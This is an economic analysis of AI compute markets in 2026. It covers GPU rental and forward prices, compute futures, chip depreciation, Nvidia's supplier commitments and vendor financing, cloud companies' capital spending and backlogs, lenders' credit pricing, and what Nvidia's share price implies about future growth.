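Compute contracts of different lengths imply forward prices, which are prices agreed today for compute delivered later. For example, if a 12-month contract costs $8 an hour and a 24-month contract costs $7, a customer on the longer contract pays $14 for one hour in each year. Subtracting $8 for the first year leaves an implied price of $6 for the second, which is 25% lower, ignoring interest.

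Silicon Data's figures suggest that the market expected much of the 2026 shortage to pass. Between May and November, the B200's spot price rose by 28%, the price of a 12-month contract by 22%, and that of a 24-month contract by only 14%. If all three had started at 100 in May, the implied price of the 24-month contract's second year would have risen only to 106. The actual starting prices differed, so this figure is only illustrative.

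SpaceX's offer on the H200s is more direct evidence. The company is asking about $5 an hour for chips available in early 2027, 23% less than the spot price on November 23. In April, by contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) reported that some customers were paying more than the on-demand rate for long contracts because they were desperate to secure chips.

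None of these prices is a pure forecast. Long contracts often involve large orders, payment in advance and a risk that the customer will go bankrupt. Futures contracts would remove most of these complications. They are standard agreements, traded on an exchange, that pay out according to a published price on a later date. Suppose a lab will need a million chip-hours in December 2027 and buys futures for them at $8 each. If the price is $12 that month, the futures pay the lab $4 million, which covers the extra cost. If enough traders took part, the $8 would be roughly the price they expected, adjusted for risk.

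A compute future could be more informative than an oil future. Traders can buy oil today and store it, which ties the futures price to today's price plus the cost of storage. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that an unused chip-hour is lost. Compute futures therefore lack this tie to today's price, and the price for 2028 could be far below today's if traders expected a glut.

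So far there is little trading in compute futures to learn from. CME, the largest US futures exchange, planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on October 5, 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but it would not have approval in time from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Two more exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). CME's chief executive had complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered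 a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

Silicon Data also publishes a forward curve, but it models the curve from rental data, and the curve extends only 36 months. No market yet gives a price for compute in the 2030s, when most of the growth in a ten-year forecast would happen.

### How long do chips keep their value?

The value of an old chip depends on how much rent its owner can still charge. Suppose a used H100 brings in $15,000 a year after running costs and a buyer wants a 10% return. The buyer would pay about $37,000 if they expected that income to last three more years, but less than $14,000 if they expected it to last only one. Resale prices therefore reflect buyers' forecasts of future rents. According to SemiAnalysis, few lenders know how to make such forecasts, so most lend only if a large company guarantees the rent.

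The same question affects reported profits. A company that spends $100 billion on chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. If it spread the cost over three years, it would record $33.3 billion a year. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that cloud companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost over too many years, because Nvidia brings out much better chips every two or three years. Amazon had already shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half.

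Those who argue that AI chips have long useful lives can point to the rental market in 2026. Early that year, customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed through 2028. The H100 came out in 2022, and in late November 2026 it still rented for $2.95 an hour, several times what it costs to run. Owners have no reason to scrap a chip that earns more than its running costs, even if newer chips are much better.

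Rental prices over a longer period are less reassuring. SemiAnalysis's price for a one-year H100 contract was about $2.98 in the second half of 2023 and had fallen 43% by October 2025. A company that spreads the chip's cost over six years would have written off only a third of it in two years. The shortage then reversed most of the price drop, but it raised prices less for older chips than for newer ones. Silicon Data found that the B200's price rose much more between May and November than the prices of the H100 and the older A100.

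Five or six years is thus a believable estimate of how long chips will stay in use, but a poor guide to how fast they lose value. Those who bought H100s in 2023 have done well because a shortage arrived in the third year, but those who buy B200s at the end of 2026 may still own them when new factories and better chips lower rents.

### Could compute become ten times more expensive?

If an H100 could do the work of a software engineer who costs $250,000 a year, it would replace $28.54 of pay for each hour of the year, nearly ten times its hourly rent in late November. Labs would bid against each other for these chips, and supply could not expand fast enough to stop rents from rising towards that level. The $28.54 estimate may be low, because a chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year while an engineer works about 2,000.

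The labs' finances support the same conclusion. If a lab's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year while its computing power grows only threefold, its margin and the share of chips it uses for customers will soon have little room to rise. Much of the extra revenue would then go to chip owners as higher rents.

Expensive compute would also make the best models more competitive. Suppose a strong model needs one chip-hour for a task and its developer charges a $10 fee, while a weaker model is free but needs three chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the task costs $12 with the strong model and $6 with the weak one. At $20, it costs $30 with the strong model and $60 with the weak one. This is related to the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two products makes the better one relatively cheaper. Leading labs could then charge more and outbid newcomers for chips, while low-value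 uses such as generating short videos would become too expensive.

The argument assumes that the price of AI work stays close to an engineer's pay. Competition may prevent this. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell sharply in 2026 even as rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If users benefit from better models through lower prices, the labs have less money to bid for chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute, so Phillips goes too far in claiming that AI costs the industry more to provide than customers pay. But Anthropic's figure was down from $2.08 in the second quarter, which fits a squeeze between falling token prices and rising rents.

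Customers can also find substitutes. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can do much of their work with fairly cheap models, and that the firms using AI most are slowing their spending the most. In Ramp's July data, the heaviest users were raising their spending fastest. Demand from these firms may be less reliable than it looked in the summer.

An hour of engineering may also become less valuable if millions of AI engineers are available. Those who expect compute to be expensive answer that economists generally don't expect skilled immigration to lower wages in the long run, because more workers allow more specialisation and invention. But the evidence for that view comes from far smaller and slower changes in the supply of labour. Much valuable work also depends on slow physical processes. AI might design a drug in a day, but testing it on patients would still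 take years, and more computing would do little to shorten the trial.

The strongest reason to doubt a lasting tenfold rise is that high prices attract supply. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next decade. Ehrlich lost because producers found more metal and users found alternatives. But he would have won in some other decades, and chip factories are harder to expand than most mines.

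Rents are already high enough to attract a great deal of investment. If the equipment costs $50,000 per Blackwell chip, roughly the price in 2025, an owner who wants a 10% return over five years has to charge about $2.50 an hour. That price covers the building and $3,000 a year for electricity and staff, and it assumes that customers rent the chip 80% of the time. If the equipment now costs twice as much, the owner would have to charge $4.40. The B200's spot price on November 28 was more than double even that higher price.

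SpaceX agreed to rent out 110,000 chips until 2029 for about $11 an hour each, which suggests that it did not expect rents to rise tenfold by then. However, it may have wanted a steady income more than the highest price. Rents well above cost could last for several years, because EUV machines and chip factories will remain scarce until about 2030. Producers can build more of both within ten years, so a forecast that relies on very expensive compute is more plausible for 2029 than for 2036.

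## What do suppliers, cloud companies and lenders commit to?

Forecasts are easy to make, so how much a company would lose by being wrong is a better guide to what it believes. By that standard, speeches are the weakest evidence. City AM's *Nvidia’s $1 trillion bet keeps bubble fears at bay* reports that Jensen Huang's $1 trillion forecast of March 2026 was double his previous one, but a mistake would mainly have embarrassed him. Guidance, the forecast a company gives its investors, carries more risk because shareholders may sell or sue if it proves misleading. Customers may lose a deposit if they cancel an order, and those who have signed a binding purchase must pay even for goods they no longer want. Building a factory is riskier still, since it takes years and the factory has few other uses.

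An expensive commitment can make sense even if the company doesn't think success is likely. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and returns $400 billion in a boom and nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of a boom is above 25%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reasoned this way in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but building too slowly was the greater risk.

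### Nvidia's guidance and its orders

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its fiscal year ending in January 2028, when analysts had expected 44% (Kyal 2026, *Nvidia postQ*). On November 17 it raised the forecast to 75% (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that customers' forecasts implied sales would double, but that the company forecast 70% growth because supply was short. The lower forecast deserves more weight, because customers lose nothing by overstating their plans and have a reason to do so in a shortage.

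Revenue will also grow faster than the number of chips, because Nvidia is raising its prices and selling more equipment for each data centre. It expects about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt from its new Vera Rubin systems, compared with $25 billion from Blackwell. If it sold only Blackwell one year and only Vera Rubin the next, a 75% rise in revenue would mean only 9% more gigawatts. The actual gap will be smaller, because Vera Rubin already brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October. Each gigawatt of the new systems also does much more computing.

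Nvidia's promises to its own suppliers are harder to take back. They have risen almost eightfold in a year, while revenue has doubled:

| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| January 2026 | $95 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2026). The last comes from secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) also gives $390 billion, and puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

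Memory accounts for most of the jump in Nvidia's supply commitments between April and July, according to Kress's comments in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) attributes the jump to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory prices rose steeply over the same period, so part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than larger orders.

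Those orders are enough to support next year's guidance. If Nvidia reaches about $735 billion of revenue with a gross margin of 72–73%, the goods it sells will cost it about $200 billion. The $390 billion would therefore cover almost two years of sales at that level. Kress said in August that most of the commitments fall in the first three years, though *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that some supply agreements run to the end of the decade. These commitments do not require Nvidia to keep growing after fiscal 2028.

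In early 2025, new US export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchases it could not cancel, according to Game Industry Library (2025). If half of its present commitments became worthless, it would lose $195 billion, or nine months of profit at the rate it reported in November. Nvidia could survive that loss, so it doesn't need to be certain about demand before it makes such commitments.

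Nvidia may also be placing orders to keep factory capacity away from its rivals, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues. The article adds that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had reportedly begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable. Orders placed to block a competitor are weaker evidence of what customers will buy.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, has raised its forecasts even faster. In August 2026 it predicted that the market for server processors, the general-purpose chips that run an AI agent's software tools, would reach about $220 billion in 2030. Three months earlier, it had predicted just over $120 billion, according to Wang (2026), in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*. The forecast rose by about 80% in three months and could fall as quickly, and AMD will lose little if it is wrong.

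### What the factory owners plan for

TSMC has to risk its own money years before customers need the chips. It plans to spend as much as $56 billion in 2026, compared with about $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about AI demand because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. He decided the demand was real after questioning the cloud companies directly, as well as the chip designers who place the orders.

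TSMC expected its revenue from AI processors to grow by 55–60% a year between 2024 and 2029. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, computing would grow about 2.2-fold a year. That pace is ambitious, but well below the threefold annual growth of recent years.

Memory makers have even more reason for caution, because they have often built too much. Micron lost almost $6 billion in its 2023 fiscal year after memory prices collapsed. In December 2025 it said it could supply no more than half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted, yet it planned only $20 billion of capital expenditure for the fiscal year. Long-term contracts let these companies expand without carrying all the risk, because Nvidia has promised to buy much of what the new factories will make. An analyst who treats the contracts and the factories as separate signs of confidence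 is therefore largely double-counting Nvidia's.

### The cloud companies' spending plans

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their forecasts for the full year rose sharply until July and have barely moved since:

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
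|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft blamed its $5 billion cut on other companies delivering capacity late, so the cut isn't a sign of weak demand. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Their forecasts leave $205–225 billion for the last quarter, roughly what they spent in the third.

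Nvidia told investors to expect the five largest spenders, a group that also includes Oracle, to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, up from nearly $800 billion in 2026. Nvidia sells to all five and benefits when investors believe this forecast. Vanguard charts a lower analyst consensus of about $1.1 trillion. The table converts these plans into growth in the computing power that companies buy each year. The last column uses Matsuoka's assumption that a memory shortage limits the gain in computing per dollar to 1.11-fold a year.

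| Plan or forecast | Growth in dollars | Growth in computing | With a memory shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' spending in 2027 (Vanguard) | 1.42-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Five companies' spending in 2027 (Nvidia) | 1.63-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal 2028 | 1.75-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold |

A thousandfold rise in ten years requires doubling every year, which is in the middle of this range. So the industry is spending roughly what that growth requires for the next year or two, unless memory stays scarce, but it isn't preparing for the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI measured.

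A company can cut a spending plan more easily than it can get out of a signed contract. At the end of October, the same five companies had committed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years on leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's exceeded $800 billion. Data-centre leases can run for 15 or 20 years, so these totals are not spending plans for the next year or two, but they show that the companies would find it much harder to retreat than in 2025.

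### Two customers behind much of the backlog

Cloud companies defend this spending by pointing to their contract backlog, which is the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. The industry's total passed $2 trillion by August 2026, according to Nvidia. Order books now reach into 2028, but the same companies are reporting negative free cash flow for the first time in years, as 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) describes. Free cash flow is the cash left after capital expenditure, so when it is negative, a company must use its savings or borrow.

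OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly 40% of the $2 trillion backlog. By November 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and, according to press reports, about $300 billion from Oracle. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $269 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brings the total to about $860 billion. The share is approximate because the contracts date from different months and the labs have already used some of the computing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog and more than half of Oracle's $523 billion.

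The labs' ability to pay differs greatly. Anthropic's commitments are a little over three times its annualized revenue, while OpenAI's are almost twelve times. Both labs' commitments run for several years, so growing revenue could cover them, but revenue that plateaued, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026, could not.

Another test is to compare the backlog with the investment it is meant to justify. At the rents calculated earlier, $500 billion of data centres must bring in about $137 billion a year for five years. The $2.1 trillion that Nvidia expects the five companies to spend in 2026 and 2027 would have to bring in $2.9 trillion over the same period. A backlog of $2 trillion covers about 70% of that, or 40% without OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google use much of their computing for their own products, so they don't need outside customers to rent that part. But older data centres will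 serve some of the backlog, so not all of it will help pay for the new ones.

### When a customer can't pay

Many large computing contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Such a contract moves the risk of weak demand from the cloud company to the customer, but only while the customer can pay.

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company for five years at $8 per chip per hour, or $7 billion a year. After two years the lab goes bankrupt, and the market rent has fallen to $3. The cloud company finds a new tenant for $2.6 billion a year, which is $4.4 billion a year less than the lab was paying, or $13.1 billion less over the remaining three years. If creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the cloud company gets back $2.6 billion and is left $10.5 billion short.

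The lab will probably ask for a lower price before it files for bankruptcy. The cloud company has good reason to accept almost any offer above the market rent, so a contract at $8 may turn into one at $4. Lab bankruptcies and low rents also tend to coincide, because weak demand can cause both. The owner of the building may fare worse than the owner of the chips. US bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for a broken lease to the larger of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years' rent. A landlord with a 20-year lease can therefore lose most of the income it borrowed against.

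A backlog is thus only as reliable as the customers who owe the money. The same total includes commitments from an insurer moving its records to the cloud and from a lab that needs new investors every year.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

An order is good evidence of demand when the buyer pays with money it earned from users, but weaker evidence when the seller provided the money (vendor financing).

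Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. Tunguz (2026) estimates that it has committed $101 billion of equity investment to AI start-ups and neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations on a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years and fill, with limited exceptions, only with Nvidia's equipment. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the agreement as a residual value guaranty, which typically requires the guarantor to make up the difference if the tenant leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed amount. Peddie reports that the guarantee takes effect in stages, the first probably in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Each generation of equipment at the site could bring Nvidia $150–200 billion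 of revenue.

Nvidia promises neoclouds that it will pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does, and it takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed amount. Suppose the owner needs $600 million a year to repay its lenders and Nvidia guarantees that amount. If customers pay only $400 million, Nvidia adds $200 million. If they pay $1 billion and Nvidia's share is a quarter, Nvidia collects $100 million of the $400 million above the guarantee.

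These deals can cost a supplier less than they appear to. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets the cash back. At a gross margin of 72%, the chips cost Nvidia $2.8 billion to supply. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue at once, and if the lab later fails, Nvidia's real loss is $2.8 billion. It can therefore afford to support customers with doubtful prospects.

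That reasoning weakens in a shortage. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, Nvidia gave up the full amount for its stake, which suggests that it values the lab. Kress acknowledged that some people would call the deals circular financing, but argued that the risk is limited because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers. That argument is persuasive if one lab fails through its own mistakes, but much less so if demand for AI falls, because every lab would then want fewer chips and Nvidia would have to honour several guarantees at once. Lucent, a maker of telecoms equipment, had promised about $8 billion of financing to its customers by 2000, and lost billions when many of them went bankrupt together.

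Nvidia's figures put an upper limit on how much of its growth could depend on such support. It expects the labs it backs to contribute about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, or roughly $185 billion. Without those sales, revenue would grow 31% from the current year, to $550 billion, instead of 75%. That growth estimate is too low, because the labs would buy many chips without Nvidia's help. But other buyers also depend on investors. Venture capital firms put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia estimates that the companies spend about 70% of such money on computing.

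The average time Nvidia's customers take to pay also rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. Tunguz interprets this as Nvidia helping to fund its buyers. Nvidia says it gave the extra time to certain financially strong customers placing large orders. If so, the increase gives little information about financially weaker customers.

### Why lenders care only about failure

A lender's return has a ceiling. Suppose an AI company borrows $100 for a year at 8%. It repays $108 if it does well, and lenders recover $40 if it fails. Its shares will be worth $400 after a boom, $100 after steady growth and nothing after a failure. Two investors agree that the chance of failure is 10%, but one puts the chance of a boom at 40% and the other at zero:

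| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of boom, steady growth, failure | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0%, 90%, 10% |
| Expected value of the loan | $101.20 | $101.20 |
| Expected value of the shares | $210 | $90 |

A low interest rate shows that lenders expect repayment, but not how much they expect inference to grow. A lender who expects tenfold growth and one who expects thousandfold growth would lend on the same terms, because both expect to be repaid.

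The main measure of lenders' worry about default is the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with the government. Investors can also buy insurance against default, called a credit default swap, for a yearly premium. If p is the yearly chance of default and R is the share of the debt that lenders recover, a fair premium is p × (1 − R). A premium of 1.2% with 40% recovery implies a 2% chance of default each year. The true chance is usually lower, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk.

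Large technology companies used to pay for their data centres mostly out of profits. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold about $121 billion of bonds, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Investors separated the borrowers clearly:

| Borrower | Yearly cost of credit risk | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 40-year bond | 1.1% above government debt | October 2025 |
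| Meta's Louisiana data-centre venture | 2.25% above government debt | October 2025 |
| Oracle, five-year default insurance | 1.28% | December 2025 |
| CoreWeave, five-year default insurance | About 7% | December 2025 |

The premium for insuring Oracle's debt had been 0.36% in June 2025, before investors learned how much Oracle would borrow to build for OpenAI. If lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, the December premium implies about a 10% chance that Oracle defaults within five years. The same calculation gives a chance of over 40% for CoreWeave, a neocloud that borrowed heavily to buy chips. Microsoft also relied on OpenAI for much of its backlog, but it had the highest credit rating because its other businesses could repay its debts even if OpenAI didn't pay what it owed Microsoft.

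All four prices are from before the market swings of October and November 2026, so they are better evidence of which borrowers worried lenders than of what insurance costs now.

Lenders' terms are as informative as their prices. A CoreWeave executive said that capital markets will always fund construction for customers with strong credit ratings, according to The Information's sponsored coverage of a panel on AI finance. Nebius, another neocloud, could borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any capacity that Nebius failed to sell. Other lenders worry that chips will wear out or become obsolete within six years, and that only a few companies will want them.

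The labs have a harder time borrowing. Nvidia said in August that they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles could support, and it announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500 billion for their infrastructure. The firms had not yet raised the money at the time. If lenders were confident that demand for inference would fill the data centres, they would have less need for guarantees from Meta and Nvidia. The interest rate on a guaranteed loan mostly reflects the guarantor's finances, so it can stay low even when lenders doubt that the lab will pay.

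## What growth do share prices imply?

Shareholders, unlike lenders, gain from every extra dollar of profit, so share prices should contain information about growth that interest rates don't. Analysts extract it with a reverse discounted cash flow, which solves for the profit growth that would make a company's share price fair at a chosen discount rate. They usually apply it to Nvidia because data-centre products bring in 93% of its revenue, so its share price reflects little besides AI.

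### From a price to a growth rate

Suppose a company will pay its owners E dollars next year and raise the payment by a fraction g every year after that. At a discount rate of r, the payments are worth E/(1 + r) + E(1 + g)/(1 + r)² and so on. Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. As long as g is smaller than r, the endless sum comes to

value = E ÷ (r − g)

At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $10 a year that never grows is worth $100. If it grows by 5% a year it is worth $200, and at 8% it is worth $500. To go from a price to a growth rate, we rearrange the formula:

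g = r − E ÷ value

Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on November 20, 2026, which valued the company at about $3.05 trillion (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*). Nvidia had just announced a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, or $261 billion a year. That is 8.6% of the company's value, so an investor who wants a 10% return needs profits to grow by only 1.4% a year forever. US consumers expected inflation of 3.5% over the following year, so profits growing at 1.4% would probably be shrinking after inflation.

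Nvidia's shares were down 9.1% at $136.81 during trading on December 4, which valued the company at $3.30 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). They recovered slightly to close 7.8% down, according to KTBB's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). That implies a closing price of about $138.80 and a valuation of $3.35 trillion.

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's value | Growth for ever, 10% discount rate | Growth for ever, 12% discount rate |
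|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 (record) | About $5.8 trillion | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| November 20 | $3.05 trillion | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| December 4 | $3.35 trillion | 2.2% | 4.2% |

All three rows use the same profit figure, but investors in early October knew only the previous quarter's $59.7 billion. Using that figure would raise the 5.5% to 5.9%.

Nvidia lost nearly half its value between the first two dates, but the implied growth rate fell by only four percentage points, because small changes in a perpetual growth rate have large effects on value. The choice of discount rate changes the implied growth rate by about half as much as the crash did.

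Nobody can observe the discount rate directly. The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.01% on December 4, and investors want more than that from a risky share. A common way to estimate how much more is to multiply the extra return they want from the stock market as a whole by the share's beta, which measures how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Betas of 1.1 and 1.6 are both reasonable for Nvidia. If investors want an extra 4.5% from the market, those betas give discount rates of 10% and 12.2% once the bond yield is added.

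### Adding the company's own forecast

A single steady growth rate poorly describes a company that expects its revenue to rise by 75% next year. A two-stage calculation treats that year separately and solves for the growth rate after it.

Nvidia's guidance implies revenue of about $735 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. With slightly lower margins than in the latest quarter, that would leave a profit of roughly $400 billion. If profit then changes at a steady rate g, the formula applies with $400 billion as E. At the December 4 price and a 10% discount rate, g is −1.9%, so investors who believed the guidance could expect profits to shrink by 1.9% a year forever after that and still earn 10% a year.

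A sudden drop may be easier to picture than an endless decline. Suppose profit is $400 billion in the first year, falls to a level L in the second, and then grows by 3% a year, roughly with inflation. At a discount rate of 10%,

value = 400 ÷ 1.1 + L ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ 1.1

For a value of $3,350 billion, L is $230 billion, so profit could fall by 43% in the second year. Here are both versions for each date:

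| Date in 2026 | Discount rate | Steady yearly change after the first year | Or second-year profit, growing 3% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 10% | +3.1% | $419 billion |
| October 6 | 12% | +5.1% | $549 billion |
| November 20 | 10% | −3.1% | $207 billion |
| November 20 | 12% | −1.1% | $271 billion |
| December 4 | 10% | −1.9% | $230 billion |
| December 4 | 12% | About 0% | $302 billion |

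The decline could also come much later. Ten years of $400 billion, followed by a fall of about 60% and then growth of 3% a year, would justify the December 4 price just as well.

In the summer of 2026, when an index of chip shares had gained about 60% since January, The Next Web's *AI bosses say demand is ‘almost unlimited’* argued that prices assumed years of flawless execution. The table shows a more moderate requirement for Nvidia at its October peak. To justify that price at a 10% discount rate, the company had to meet its guidance and then roughly keep up with inflation. That is demanding for a chip maker with a 75% gross margin, but it is far below the growth in most forecasts of inference.

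These calculations make the generous assumption that all of Nvidia's profit goes to its shareholders. In the quarter to October, Nvidia spent $28.1 billion, or 43% of its profit, on dividends and share buybacks. It has put some of the rest into AI labs that may fail. The profit figure itself is also in doubt. US regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*). On December 4 the company delayed its quarterly filing and said investors could no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its financial controls. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026), thinks the notice indicates that the accounts contain no misstatement. If a quarter of the reported profit never reached shareholders, the December 4 price would require growth of 1.0% a year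 instead of a decline of 1.9%.

Phillips used another common method, which assumes a future selling price instead of forecasting profits into the distant future. He supposed that an investor wants to earn 10% a year for five years and can then sell at 20 times earnings. The share would have to be worth $202 in 2031, so Nvidia would have to earn $10.11 a share, 20% more than the $8.39 it earned over the past four quarters. Phillips calculates that total profit would have to grow by only 7.9% over the whole five years. The difference could come from dividends and from share buybacks, which divide the profit among fewer shares.

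The weak point is the assumed multiple of 20. Earnings per share must rise by 61% by 2031 if buyers then will pay only 15 times earnings, but can fall by 20% if they will pay 30 times. Choosing a multiple for 2031 means assuming how much earnings will grow after that, which is the hardest thing to estimate.

### From Nvidia's price to AI software

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and effective altruism, tried to work out how much economic value investors expected from AI. He began by comparing Nvidia with other companies, so that the market-wide discount rate largely cancelled out. If an average company trades at 20 times earnings and Nvidia at 40 times, for example, Nvidia's earnings must eventually double relative to the average.

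Todd assumed that data-centre chips last about four years, so the owners of $100 billion of chips must earn at least $25 billion a year from them to recover the purchase price, plus enough to cover other equipment and electricity and make a profit. AI software companies pay those owners, so their revenue must be larger still. The software's users get more value from it than they pay, or they wouldn't buy it. Todd concluded that Nvidia's share price was consistent with AI software creating trillions of dollars of value. That was a couple of percent of world output, far less than one would expect if AI were about to automate most jobs.

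One critic objected that you can't infer revenue from a share price, because investors value future profits, and many combinations of revenue, margin and timing lead to the same value. The most anyone can say is that a scenario fits the price. Todd accepted that he needed an assumption about margins. He replied that Nvidia's were already so high that they would more likely fall than rise, in which case the chip market would have to be even larger to support the price. The reply is sound, but it gives only a lower limit on revenue, and only if investors expect Nvidia to keep its market share.

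Todd's year-by-year path assumed that Nvidia's revenue would grow by about 35% annually, from $60.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $150 billion in fiscal 2027. Nvidia is on course for about $420 billion. Shareholders gained much less than this suggests, because investors had already paid for a large part of the growth. Quarterly profit has more than quadrupled since the spring of 2024, from $14.9 billion to $65.3 billion, while the company's value has risen by only about half from a little over $2 trillion at the start of May 2024.

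Todd's comparison now implies that Nvidia's earnings will fall relative to the average company's, rather than rise. If an average company still trades at 20 times next year's earnings, Nvidia's forward multiple of 8.2 on November 20 implied that its earnings would eventually fall by 59% relative to the average.

### Thirty million chips or thirty billion

A later post on LessWrong tried to go from Nvidia's value to the number of AI chips the world would make. For 2027 the author could use analysts' forecast of $250 billion in sales. The post assumed that 92% of this would come from AI chips, at $18,000 each, and that Nvidia would have 80% of the market:

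$250 billion × 0.92 ÷ $18,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16 million chips

If we read those as H100s, 16 million is about a fifth of what the industry would sell in 2027 on the current trend.

For later years, the author ran a reverse discounted cash flow with discount rates of 10–13% and long-run growth of 2–4%. Under those assumptions, Nvidia's share price implied that its cash flow would grow by 15–28% a year until 2029. The author converted this growth into chip numbers and got 15 million to 250 million chips a year by 2030, and 30 million to 30 billion a year by 2035.

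Most of this thousandfold range comes from the conversion. In these estimates, the assumed annual fall in chip prices ranges from zero to 30%. After ten years of falling by 30%, a chip costs 3% of its original price, so the same revenue buys 35 times as many. Nvidia's assumed market share in 2035 ranges from 20% to 90%, which multiplies the range by another 4.5. Together these two assumptions produce a 160-fold range, even with Nvidia's value held fixed. Margins and growth rates account for the remaining factor of about six.

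Two imaginary companies each earn $200 billion a year. Investors expect both to grow at the same rate, so both have the same value.

| | Near-monopoly | Commodity maker |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit on each chip | $15,000 | $100 |
| Chips sold | 13 million | 2 billion |
| Market share | 90% | 20% |
| Chips sold by the whole industry | 15 million | 10 billion |

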